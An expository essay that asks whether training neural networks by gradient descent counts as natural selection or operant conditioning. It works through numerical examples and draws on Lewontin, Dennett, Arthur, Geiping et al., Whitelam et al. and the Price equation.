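# Is gradient-descent training Darwinian selection, Skinnerian reinforcement, or neither?

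## How neural networks are trained, and what they are compared with

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start more or less random, and a training procedure changes them a little at a time until the network's outputs are good by some chosen measure. This process produces both image classifiers and the language models behind chatbots.

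Like network training, natural selection and operant conditioning (learning from reward and punishment) turn poor performance into good performance without anyone planning the result. Natural selection acts on populations of organisms, while operant conditioning acts on the behaviour of a single animal. Some writers regard network training as a case of one or the other. Others object that training calculates which way to change the weights, whereas evolution and conditioning rely on trial and error. The disagreement matters in practice because people use these comparisons to predict what goals a trained AI system will end up with.

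### Weights, loss and gradient

A network turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. In a network that chooses among answers, the last layer produces one score per answer. A formula called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A higher score means a higher probability, and the probabilities sum to 1.

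Training needs a number, called the loss, that measures how wrong the network's output is. When the correct answer is known, the loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to that answer. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1 and about 1.61 when it is 0.2, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases slightly, with all the others held still. If the slope is positive, lowering the weight lowers the loss; if it is negative, raising the weight does. Gradient descent applies this to every weight at once:

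new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a number that sets the length of the step. It is usually small because the slopes are accurate only near the current weights.

One could measure the slopes by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network, but a model with billions of weights would need billions of runs for a single step. Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one backward pass. It uses the chain rule of calculus, by which the slope along a chain of dependent quantities is the product of the slopes of its links. Suppose the score for an answer is a weight w times an earlier layer's output of 0.5. The score then rises by 0.5 per unit of w. If the loss falls by 0.8 per unit of score, the slope for w is −0.8 × 0.5 = −0.4. The calculation reuses the −0.8 for every other weight that feeds the score, and it reuses the products from later layers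 when it reaches earlier ones. The whole pass takes about as much computation as running the network a few times.

In practice, engineers estimate the gradient from a random batch of examples instead of all their data, take a step, and then draw another batch. This is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. "Stochastic" refers to the random choice of examples. Once a batch is drawn, the direction of the step is fixed.

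### Where the training signal comes from

A large language model usually begins with pretraining, in which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of existing text. The right answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Developers then commonly keep the same loss but switch the data to labelled examples, such as questions paired with answers that somebody has judged to be good.

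In reward training, or reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and a person, a program or another model scores them. The update then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A program that checks mathematics problems may mark a final answer wrong without giving the correct one. Even so, the usual methods convert such scores into a gradient and then change the weights by the rule above. One reason the dispute is hard to settle in a sentence is that "training" covers procedures that share this last step but differ in the steps before it.

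### One step, worked through

A very small example model has two possible answers to one question, A (correct) and B (wrong). Its current scores are 0 for A and 1.386 for B, which give A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8. To keep the arithmetic short, the two scores are themselves the model's weights.

Suppose we now train it on an example labelled A, with a learning rate of 1. For a softmax with this loss, the slope for each score is the answer's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the other. The slopes are therefore 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for A and 0.8 − 0 = +0.8 for B. The update subtracts these slopes, so A's score rises by 0.8 and B's falls by 0.8.

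| Answer | Score before | Probability before | Slope of the loss | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0 | 0.20 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| B (wrong) | 1.386 | 0.80 | +0.8 | 0.586 | 0.45 |

The loss drops from 1.61 to 0.59. A second step on the same example raises A's probability to about 0.75, and a third raises it to about 0.83. The steps shrink because the slopes get smaller as A's probability approaches 1. In a real network, the scores depend on weights further back, and backpropagation uses the −0.8 and +0.8 to calculate the slopes for those weights.

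The model didn't have to produce an answer for this training update. It computed two probabilities, and the update was calculated from those and the label. In reward training, the same model would first have to produce an answer, which would be B four times out of five.

### Natural selection and operant conditioning

To say that training is natural selection is to say that it meets certain conditions, so the conditions need stating. The standard version comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin; Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls it perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave three principles:

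1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: the different variants survive and reproduce at different rates in different environments.
3. Heritability: parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations.

Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve as long as these three conditions hold. Inheritance does not have to be genetic, and any mechanism will do, including cultural transmission. There also does not have to be a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other.

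Even molecules can undergo Darwinian selection. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who used an enzyme to let strands of RNA copy themselves in a test tube. Occasional copying errors produced mutants. When a chemical that slowed copying was present, the original strand took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant mutant took 2.0 minutes, so the mutant spread. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute and the mutant had no advantage.

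A population under stabilising selection can meet Lewontin's conditions without changing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains. The article also notes that Lewontin's 1970 version of the third condition requires a correlation in fitness between parents and offspring, while his 1978 version requires offspring to inherit their parents' traits. Neural networks raise a harder problem, because someone has to say what the individuals are before applying the conditions, and an ordinary training run has only one network, which changes in place and leaves no offspring. Arthur's *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) loosens the conditions instead. It requires no population or reproduction, only random variation, states that persist for different lengths of time, and some memory of recent states, and it counts neural networks among the cases.

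In operant conditioning, an animal does something, a consequence follows, and the behaviour becomes more or less frequent because of that consequence. A rat presses a lever, food arrives, and the rat presses more often. The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who developed the theory, described this change as "making a response more probable or, in actual fact, more frequent" (*Science and Human Behavior*, chapter 5, excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation). In classical conditioning, by contrast, an animal learns that one event predicts another, regardless of what the animal does.

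In another of the Foundation's excerpts, Skinner says that reinforcement changes the future probability of responses of the same class, since the lever press that earned the food is over and cannot be strengthened. This makes the comparison with networks natural, because a softmax is a set of probabilities over classes of response. But a changed probability is only one part of the definition, which also requires a response and a consequence that follows it. In the labelled step above, A became more frequent although the model had not done anything and no consequence had followed. Reward training appears to have all three parts.

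Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, reserves "operant" for learning that adds new behaviours to an animal's repertoire, and uses "instrumental" for the broad category that also includes making existing behaviours more or less common. Here "operant conditioning" has the broad sense.

### Dennett's Tower of Generate-and-Test

The question about neural networks comes from a scheme in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett combined natural selection and conditioning. In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), he ranked creatures by how they arrive at good behaviour. He called the ranking the Tower of Generate-and-Test and admitted that it was "outrageously oversimplified".

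Darwinian creatures are at the lowest level. Mutation and recombination of genes generate candidate organisms blindly, meaning without information about which will succeed. These organisms are then tested in the world, and the best designs survive. A purely Darwinian creature cannot improve during its life. If its design is bad, it dies, and any improvement must come from organisms with different genes.

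Skinnerian creatures, the next level up, have designs that events can still adjust after birth. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett explains that such an animal tries different actions one by one until one works. It recognizes success only through a positive or negative signal, which adjusts the probability that it will repeat the action. Evolution has to supply the wiring that makes the right things rewarding, and an animal born with the signals reversed is doomed. Like Skinner, Dennett held that conditioning continues the process of natural selection within a lifetime rather than merely resembling it. Popperian creatures, a level higher, test actions against an inner model of the world before risking them, and Gregorian creatures, above them, also use tools that others have devised, especially words.

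In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett placed neural networks on the Skinnerian floor. He described simple networks that start out more or less randomly wired and then have their connections adjusted by "the history of reinforcement they encounter". He grouped associationism, behaviourism and connectionism (the study of such networks) as "ABC learning", and said that the networks change through Hebbian rules and their descendants. A Hebbian rule, in its basic form, strengthens the connection between two units that are active together. Backpropagation, already widely used by then, computes how each connection affects an error. Dennett's classification therefore does not settle whether networks trained by gradient descent are Skinnerian.

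People still link neural networks with behaviourism, often as a criticism. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who sees the empiricist approach to mind as needing little more than "an operation for adjusting weights relative to reinforcement signals". Buckner argues that deep learning is not behaviourism, because many recent advances came from adding components that act as memory, imagination or attention. This is a good reply about what the networks contain, but it does not settle what kind of process sets their weights.

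The Tower rests on a much stronger claim. According to Godfrey-Smith, Dennett has argued since a paper of the mid-1970s that nothing ever becomes better adapted without some process of generating and testing variants "at the bottom of it". Dennett's argument is that good design is too improbable to arise by chance alone. To illustrate this, Dennett (2001), in *In Darwin's Wake, Where Am I?*, borrows a calculation of the odds that a monkey would type *Hamlet* by accident: 1 in 50, multiplied by itself 150,000 times. The only explanation Dennett accepts for such unlikely designs is a mindless search that keeps its lucky accidents. Earlier products of the search can speed up later search, and Dennett calls these "cranes". A "skyhook" would be a source of design with no such history, and so a miracle. Dennett rejects Picasso's boast that he did not search but found.

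A labelled gradient step seems to improve a network without any search, and whether that is a problem for Dennett's claim depends on what "at the bottom" means. If generate-and-test need only occur somewhere in the history of a good design, gradient descent fits the claim. It is a crane, built by humans who evolved and then worked out calculus and backpropagation with a good deal of trial and error. But that reading implies nothing about how training itself works. If every improvement must come from trying variants and keeping the better ones, the worked example is at least an apparent counterexample, because A's probability rose from 0.20 to 0.55 and nobody tried a variant.

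One view is that training is Darwinian selection, because variants inside the process compete and the more successful ones take over. Another is that it is Skinnerian reinforcement, because the consequences of what a network does change how often it does the same thing again. The third view is that it is neither, because a gradient gives the direction of improvement in advance and the network can improve without trying out blind variants.

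## The case that training is a form of natural selection

Anyone who calls training a form of selection has to explain how selection can work on a single network. Arthur came to this problem from biology, where some scientists think that life and the environment together keep the Earth habitable, an idea known as Gaia. Richard Dawkins and Stephen Jay Gould objected that Gaia could not have evolved, because there is only one Earth and it does not reproduce. Arthur answers by defining a wider process, cumulative selection, which includes natural selection in populations but can also happen to a single system.

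### Selection with one lottery ticket

In full, Arthur's three conditions for cumulative selection on a system's features are:

1. Variation: the values of the features vary randomly over time.
2. Differential persistence: some states of the system last longer than others.
3. Memory: the persistence of the current state is similar to that of recent states.

Persistence here is the time a state takes to change by some set amount. A random change that makes the system less persistent is soon followed by another, while a state that is more persistent tends to stay, so the system ends up spending most of its time in lasting states. Arthur calls the feature values that make a state last "adaptations". When the system is a population and the features are its members' traits, the three conditions become Lewontin's.

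Arthur's main example adapts a game from Dawkins and the philosopher Karen Neander. A single lottery ticket carries 23 random letters, and the target is METHINKSITISLIKEAWEASEL. On each turn, the player keeps the letters that match and redraws the others at random. The better the ticket, the longer it keeps its current set of matches. With no letters right, the chance of at least one new match on the next turn is 59%, but with 22 right it is only 4%. Memory matters because the ticket can build on its matches only if it keeps them. If matched letters also changed too often, the search would be no better than guessing.

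Arthur's formulas give these expected search times:

| Method | Expected number of guesses | Time at one guess per second |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw all 23 letters every time | about 3.5 × 10³² | about 10²⁵ years |
| Keep matches, but only in order from left to right | 576 | about 10 minutes |
| Keep any match | about 97 | under 2 minutes |

Adding more players hardly helps the random search, since a billion players with a billion guesses each could expect to match a sequence of only about 12 letters. Keeping partial successes helps far more, and a single ticket can do that. The ticket doesn't meet Lewontin's conditions, since it has no rivals and doesn't reproduce. Some philosophers, including Elliott Sober, hold that selection requires a population by definition. Arthur replies that people select a dish from a single menu. Whether or not the process counts as selection, the arithmetic shows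 that random changes can produce a very unlikely result without a population.

### From the ticket to the network

Arthur applies this to stochastic gradient descent (SGD) by treating the network as the system and its weights as the features. The weights vary randomly because each update uses a random selection of the data. Weights change more slowly near the optimum, where their gradients are smaller, so better weights persist longer. A small learning rate provides the memory. Arthur concludes that SGD performs cumulative selection on the weights, but includes this case "mostly to stimulate ideas".

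The two-answer model fits the second condition, since its steps shrank as A's probability rose. But weights persist wherever the slope of the loss is close to zero, even if the loss is high. A network stuck on a high plateau would therefore count as adapted, since Arthur defines an adaptation as whatever increases persistence.

In *Induction, Popper, and machine learning*, Nielson and Elton (2021) defend a broader version of the view. They start from Donald Campbell's claim that all new knowledge comes from variation and selection. They reduce this process to proposing solutions, measuring how well they work, keeping the better ones and repeating. The variants don't have to be random or inherit anything from one another. One of Campbell's examples is a paramecium, a single-celled organism, that meets an obstacle and tries one direction after another until it can move.

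They describe deep learning as two such processes, one inside the other. The inner loop measures the loss, calculates its slope and uses that to try to improve the weights. The outer loop trains again with different hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that aren't part of the network's weights. The outer loop is clearly variation and selection, because engineers run several versions and keep the best. The inner loop fits less well, because plain SGD keeps every step, including those that raise the loss, without checking whether the new weights are better than the old ones.

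Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, compare evolution with network training from the standpoint of neuroscience and call both "blind" fitting processes. In their account, brains and artificial networks adjust a huge number of parameters to a huge number of examples until the behaviour is right, without working out the rules that produced the examples. Their example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network with 140 million parameters. After training on 200 million images of 8 million people, it could recognize people who weren't in the training data. They argue that it does this by interpolating between the faces it has seen, and that the same network, trained only on Western faces, would be worse at telling East Asian faces apart.

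The comparison is a good one for results, since evolution and training both produce working designs that can look as if someone had thought them through. But evolution is blind in two senses. It has no understanding of what it is making, and mutations arise regardless of whether they will help. Gradient descent is blind only in the first sense. It needs no theory of faces, but backpropagation calculates which changes to the weights will reduce the error.

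### What corresponds to evolution?

Another argument for the Darwinian view is that training corresponds to evolution, and human learning corresponds to in-context learning. In in-context learning, a finished model picks up a task from the instructions or examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. The machine-learning researcher Buckman makes this argument in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, which lists ways in which training is unlike human learning. Training needs far more text than any person reads, it stops before the model goes into use, and training on one skill can wreck another. Buckman thinks these differences look strange only because people compare training with human learning when they should compare it with evolution.

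Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, accepts part of this case. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called pretraining "crappy evolution", meaning a practical way to give a model a lot of built-in knowledge and ability to start from. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within minutes, an ability evolution must have built in. But Karpathy said "we're not doing training by evolution", because language models learn by imitating human-written text.

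Patel objected that evolution doesn't supply much knowledge. Human DNA holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in the brain, so evolution must have supplied a way of learning. Buckman concedes a similar point, that large language models already have more parameters than human DNA could account for. Karpathy answered that pretraining both stores facts and builds the internal machinery for in-context learning. If so, pretraining does part of what evolution does and part of what a lifetime's study does. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in another of Patel's interviews, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), placing both pretraining and reinforcement learning somewhere between human evolution and human learning.

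In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes instead compares the genome to the code that engineers write for a learning system, so engineers take the place of evolution. Running that code to train a model corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and the trained model corresponds to an adult. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes allows evolution a small role, as an automated search over network architectures or hyperparameters, if the engineers run one. Byrnes also imagines a demigod called Ev, who designs humans and gives them innate drives such as a liking for sweet food. Ev represents the programmers who choose an AI system's reward function.

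Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that keep learning while in use, and the 2021 essay acknowledges that GPT-3, an early large language model, already learned in a limited sense after training. Unlike Byrnes's mapping, Buckman's captures how a slow process produces today's language models, which can then adapt quickly with their weights fixed. Byrnes's mapping accounts better for the small size of the genome. Neither mapping shows that gradient descent works by selection, because a slow process can produce a fast learner either by trial and error or by calculation. The search over architectures and hyperparameters, which is also Nielson and Elton's outer loop, is the only part of these mappings that involves comparing variants and keeping the winners.

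### Breeders and rolling balls

Arthur anticipates the objection that the gradient biases the variation. He replies that selective breeding also controls how offspring vary, and it still meets Lewontin's conditions even though nobody calls it natural selection.

Training only partly resembles selection. A farmer who breeds from the best milkers shifts the next generation towards higher yields by choosing among cows that already differ, without needing to know which genes matter. The mutations behind those differences arose without regard to milk. A gradient step changes a single model, with no variants to compare, by calculating how every weight affects the loss. It is closer to a geneticist working out from one cow's genome which edits would raise her yield and making them all at once, which most people would call engineering.

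A breeder would train the two-answer model by making several copies, changing their scores at random and keeping the copy that gave A the highest probability, whereas the gradient step needed no copies.

The three conditions may also be too broad, because even a ball rolling in a bowl can meet them. Imagine the ball rolling down the side of a bowl of syrup, so slowly that its speed depends only on the steepness of the slope. This is gradient descent in very small steps. The ball crosses the steep parts quickly and spends longer near the bottom, so its positions differ in persistence. It never jumps, so it has memory. It fails only the first condition, because its movement isn't random. If someone shakes the bowl gently, the ball meets all three.

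The shaken ball is a fair stand-in for SGD. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, set out a common approximation for small learning rates:

change in weights = −gradient × time + random jostling

The gradient here is computed over the whole dataset, and the noise comes from using only a sample of the data. Physicists use the same form of equation for a particle that drifts downhill while molecules collide with it. Anyone who says that SGD performs selection on the weights should also say that the particle's motion performs selection on its position.

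Arthur could accept that result. The definition would still exclude, for example, random guessing, which has no memory, and a sieve that sorts gravel, which generates no new variation. The more serious difficulty is that randomness plays a different role in the two cases. The lottery ticket changes only through random redraws, whereas the ball would reach the bottom of a smooth bowl without any shaking. Shaking might help if the bowl had dents where the ball could get stuck, and researchers have long suspected that sampling noise helps networks in this way. Training a network without the noise would test that suspicion.

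### Training without the noise

Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures. Ordinary SGD, with 128 pictures per step, reached 95.70% accuracy on pictures held back from training. When they used all 50,000 pictures for every step and kept the other settings the same, accuracy fell to 75.42%.

This comparison is weaker evidence that noise matters than it looks, because the second network had taken only 300 steps, compared with 117,000 for the first. With 3,000 steps and a gentler schedule of learning rates, training on the full dataset reached 87.36% accuracy. Capping the length of the gradient to prevent very large steps raised accuracy to 93.85%. Geiping and colleagues then doubled the learning rate and added a penalty to the loss, and accuracy rose to 95.68%, level with SGD.

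The penalty came from earlier mathematical work showing that training in small batches behaves roughly as if the loss had an extra term. That term is large where the loss is steep for individual batches, so it steers the network towards weights that suit every batch. Geiping and colleagues added the term to the loss directly and calculated it on fixed groups of pictures. At the higher learning rate, the penalty was worth about two percentage points.

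The training program was still flipping and cropping the pictures at random. The last experiment replaced this with ten altered copies of each picture, made in advance and never changed, so nothing in the procedure was random once the starting weights had been set. The network reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged dataset.

They also added noise back to the original full-dataset training. One simple kind of random noise lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, and another raised it to 79.25%, still far below SGD. These results suggest that randomness alone doesn't explain why SGD works. They don't show that noise is useless, since other researchers cited in the paper had more success with noise shaped like the noise from small batches.

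These results are strong evidence against random variation as the explanation of why training improves a network. The last network failed Arthur's first condition and learned about as well as the one that met it. It started from random weights, but a single random start isn't a series of variants. The evidence is limited, since the fully deterministic result comes from one dataset of small pictures and a method that takes too much computation for everyday use. Language models could differ, but those who think the noise is essential now need to show that it is.

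Part of Arthur's idea is still right. The penalty favours weights that each batch leaves almost unchanged, which are persistent weights in Arthur's sense, and ordinary SGD has the same bias even without the penalty. So differential persistence may well account for a couple of points of accuracy, while the slope of the loss accounts for most of the rest.

A defender of the Darwinian view could count any change as variation, as Nielson and Elton nearly do, but then the ball in the unshaken bowl would qualify as well as training on the full dataset. It seems better to look for selection outside the noisy changes to a single set of weights. Selection might occur among competing circuits inside the network. Or the link might be mathematical, since under certain assumptions a population of randomly mutating variants moves, on average, along the gradient.

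## When mutation and selection amount to gradient descent

Suppose a breeder trains the two-answer model by trial and error, tossing two coins to make each mutant. One coin decides whether A's score goes up or down by 0.1, and the other does the same for B's score. The breeder keeps a mutant unless its loss is higher than the original's 1.61.

| Change to A's score | Change to B's score | Loss afterwards | Kept? |
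|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 1.61 | yes |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 1.45 | yes |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | 1.61 | yes |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | 1.77 | no |

A's score rises by an average of 0.033 across the three survivors, and B's falls by the same amount. The labelled gradient step raised A's score by 0.8 and lowered B's by 0.8, so mutation and selection move the scores in the same direction, but more slowly. Two of the survivors shift both scores equally, which has no effect on a softmax, and their changes cancel in the average.

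### Why the average points along the gradient

The same thing happens with any number of weights, under certain assumptions. Let fitness be the negative of the loss. In each generation, a parent splits into an exact copy and a mutant, and one of the two becomes the next parent. Chance plays a part in which one survives, but a fitter mutant has a better chance. The argument needs six assumptions:

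1. Fitness depends only on the genome, by a rule that never changes.
2. The genome is a fixed-length list of numbers that can vary continuously, like a network's weights.
3. Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
4. Mutations are vanishingly small.
5. The population never has more than two members.
6. Genomes never mix, whether through sex or through the transfer of genes between organisms.

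If fitness is the height of a hillside, then over a tiny distance the hillside is a flat slope, and the height a mutation gains depends only on its length and its angle from uphill. Two mutations of equal length, one pointing 30 degrees to the left of uphill and the other 30 degrees to the right, are equally likely to arise and to survive, so their sideways parts cancel on average. A mutation that points uphill and its exact opposite are also equally likely to arise, but the uphill one is more likely to survive. The average surviving mutation therefore points straight uphill, along the gradient of fitness, which is the direction in which the loss falls fastest.

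The argument doesn't need all of these assumptions. It also works for a large population if mutations are so rare that each one spreads to everybody or dies out before the next arrives. It works for many simultaneous mutations if the whole population mixes its genes freely, because each tiny mutation then spreads or dies out according to its own effect on fitness. But if mutations are more common in some directions, the average path leans that way, and if they are large, the path depends on the curve of the hillside as well as its slope.

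### How fast the average moves

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, worked out the speed as well as the direction. They adapted a result from the 1990s about simulated particles. Their procedure trains a single network:

1. Add a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
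2. Measure the change in the loss, ΔU.
3. If the loss has not risen, keep the mutation. If it has, keep the mutation with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise go back to the old weights.

The number β sets the strength of selection. At β = 0 every mutation survives, and at infinite β no harmful mutation does. For small mutations, the average change per trial is:

finite β: −(βσ²/2) × gradient

infinite β: −(σ/√(2π)) × gradient ÷ length of the gradient

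The first formula is ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Before selection, the mutations average to zero. When βΔU is small, e^(−βΔU) is about 1 − βΔU, so selection removes a harmful mutation with probability βΔU. The removed mutations would have contributed βσ²/2 times the gradient to the average, so removing them leaves an average step of the same size in the opposite direction, toward lower loss. The factor of ½ appears because only half of all mutations are harmful.

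In the two-answer model, with σ = 0.1 and β = 1, the learning rate is 0.005. An average trial raises A's score by only 0.004, while the random part of the change is about 0.1. Matching the single gradient step of 0.8 would take about 200 trials if the slopes stayed the same. Over those trials, the random changes to each score would typically add up to about 1.4, more than the 0.8 of progress. A single run could therefore end far from the gradient step's result, and the steady movement is visible only in the average of many runs.

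The second formula gives steps in the same direction, but their length no longer depends on how steep the loss is. With σ = 0.1, A's score rises by an average of 0.028 per trial, and it would rise by the same amount on a slope ten times as steep. Whitelam and colleagues liken this to clipped gradient descent, in which engineers limit the length of each step.

They tested both formulas by training small networks to reproduce a sine wave. The first test used a network with 90 weights and rejected every harmful mutation. Single runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely, though the largest weights differed somewhat. The second test used the same rule on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. The average of 100 runs was almost identical to the network that gradient descent produced.

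A third test used a network with one layer of 256 nodes and set β to 1,000, which let some harmful mutations survive. Single runs then looked little like gradient descent, although the average of 1,000 runs still followed it approximately. A network can still learn from somewhat larger mutations, but it no longer follows the path of gradient descent, and with very large ones it doesn't learn in any reasonable time.

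These results confirm the mathematics well, but they also show how many more trials mutation and selection need to follow the same path as gradient descent. In the first test, each gradient step corresponded to ten mutations in a single run, and to 10,000 trials across all the runs in the averaged curve. A single run also learns, but erratically. The inefficiency grows with the size of the network. At infinite β, the average progress per trial is about 0.4σ however many weights there are, while the length of a mutation grows with the square root of their number. In the network with 7,489 parameters, a typical mutation is about 87σ long, so average progress is about half a percent of the mutation's length. With a billion weights, it would be about one part in 80,000.

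### Selection in a population

Suppose the breeder now keeps a population with equal numbers of three variants, instead of a single model. The variants answer A with probability 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and each leaves offspring in proportion to how often it is right. A variant's relative fitness is its number of offspring divided by the population average.

| Variant | Probability of A | Share before | Relative fitness | Share after |
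|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1/3 | 0.5 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 1.0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1/2 |

The average probability of A rises from 0.200 to 0.233. The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, divides any such change into two parts:

change in the mean trait = covariance of relative fitness and trait + average change from parent to offspring, weighted by fitness

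Each variant differs from the average in fitness and in the trait, and the covariance is the average product of these two differences. The product is −0.5 × −0.1 = 0.05 for the first variant, 0 for the second, and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the third. Their average, 0.033, is the whole change, because the offspring here are exact copies and the second part is therefore zero.

The covariance also equals the trait's variance times the slope of the line that best predicts relative fitness from the trait. Here the variance is 0.0067 and the slope is 5, since relative fitness rises by 0.5 for every 0.1, and the product is again 0.033. For several traits at once, this becomes the Lande equation, named after the evolutionary biologist Russell Lande:

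change in the mean traits = covariance matrix × selection gradient

The selection gradient measures how fast relative fitness rises with each trait when the others stay the same. The covariance matrix, which records how much each trait varies and which traits vary together, works like a separate learning rate for each direction. If two independent traits affect fitness equally but one has ten times the variance, its average changes ten times as fast. If cows that give more milk also tend to be larger, breeding for milk produces larger cows. Only variation that offspring inherit contributes to these changes. Breeders use a one-trait version of this equation to predict the next generation's yield.

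Grimmer (2026) therefore rejects the common idea that evolution is the standard example of a search without gradients, writing in *Direct From Darwin* that "fitness gradients are what selection implicitly and automatically computes". This fairly describes how the population's average moves. But no individual contains the gradient, and the slope of 5 can be found only by comparing the three variants.

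Otwinowski and LaMont (2019), in *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection*, show that selection is a kind of gradient ascent that moves a population along the natural gradient of its average fitness. The natural gradient is the direction of steepest ascent when distance is measured by how much the population's make-up changes, whereas the ordinary gradient measures distance in units of the traits. Their derivation starts from the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows in proportion to its fitness relative to the average.

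They also relate selection to Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature and can reach the top of a simple rounded hill in one step. For example, a trait might start with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1, on a hill where fitness falls by half the squared distance from a peak at 3. By their formulas, selection for a time t moves the mean to 3t/(1 + t) and shrinks the variance to 1/(1 + t). At t = 1 the mean is 1.5 and the variance 0.5, and at t = 9 they are 2.7 and 0.1. As t grows without limit, the mean approaches 3, which Newton's method reaches in one step, but the population's variation shrinks toward zero.

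Selection uses up variation because it adds no new variants. In the breeder's population, selection alone could never raise the average above 0.3, the best variant's value. Raising it further would require mutation or recombination.

### One equation for selection and training

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, starts from the Price equation and writes natural selection and most training methods in the same form:

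change in parameters = M f + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each parameter. The metric M scales the step by different amounts in different directions. The bias b covers changes that don't come directly from the current slope, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

| Process | Metric M | Bias b | Noise ξ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | covariance of the traits | changes between parent and offspring | chance in survival and reproduction |
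| SGD | learning rate | none | random choice of data |
| Newton's method | inverse of the curvature | none | none |
| Adam | learning rate divided by the recent size of the gradient | momentum | random choice of data |

Adam is a widely used variant of SGD that keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares. The common form makes these methods easy to compare. Selection and Newton's method, for example, both multiply a slope by a matrix, but selection's matrix comes from the variation in the population, while Newton's method calculates its matrix from the curvature at a single point.

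Frank calls the law's basic form "simply a notational partition of change". It divides a change into parts and names them. The Price equation holds whatever caused the change. If the breeder's three variants had been equally good and the third had spread by luck, the covariance would still have been 0.033, because relative fitness here measures only how many offspring each variant left.

When the Price equation is applied to a single network, that network is the whole population, so its relative fitness is always 1 and the covariance is zero. Read literally, the equation puts the entire gradient step in its second part, the change from parent to offspring, and none in the selection part. Frank moves the step into the M f term by letting the population shrink to a point and replacing the covariance matrix with some other metric, such as a learning rate chosen by an engineer. The algebra is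 sound, but a single network has no variants, so M no longer describes differences among them.

Grimmer makes a related complaint, that the law is "taxonomic rather than generative". It sorts the parts of an algorithm without showing what kind of evolving population would behave like it. Grimmer tries to fill the gap by starting with a large asexual population and dividing it into lineages. The average genome of each lineage climbs the fitness gradient, with the lineage's variance as the learning rate, and also drifts at random. The lineages add up to the original population only if the drift has the right size. To a first approximation:

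variance of the drift = variance added by mutation − growth in the lineage's variance since the last generation

SGD and several approximations to Newton's method fit this scheme once the required noise is added, while Adam fits only after a change to its momentum. Ordinary training doesn't add this noise, and Geiping and colleagues trained an image classifier without any randomness at all. Grimmer's result therefore shows how to make SGD simulate evolution, but it doesn't show that ordinary SGD already does.

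Grimmer also objects that the acceptance rule and the "temperature" in Whitelam and colleagues' procedure come from physics, so the result is of little use to biologists. Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic's *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* avoids that problem by using a population-genetics model that matches SGD in the limit of small steps. According to Grimmer, the paper uses this match to compare two known effects. Networks often do well in flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights do little harm. In populations with high mutation rates, selection can likewise favour genomes that tolerate mutation over those with the highest peak fitness, an effect biologists call the survival of the flattest.

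### Where the match fails

Evolution and SGD may follow the same average path but vary around it differently. Suppose half the training examples push two weights up together and the other half push both down, so that the average slope for each weight is zero. A random batch will usually contain more of one kind, so SGD moves both weights up or both down, whereas a random mutation is just as likely to raise one and lower the other. The simple models of evolution behind the proofs leave out linked changes, but a richer model could produce them, because a run of dry years might favour thick leaves and deep roots together.

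Mutation and selection can also differ from gradient descent in the length of the step. The six assumptions fix the direction of the average step, but the survival rule determines its length. Ordinary gradient descent takes steps in proportion to the slope, and so does the finite-β procedure, but the infinite-β one doesn't. Adam also rescales its steps, though, so one can argue that mutation and selection still belong to the broad family of gradient methods.

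This reply counts too many procedures as members of the family. When mutations are tiny and equally likely in all directions, only the slope of fitness distinguishes one direction from another. Any procedure that favours fitter mutants must then move, on average, along the gradient, whatever its other features.

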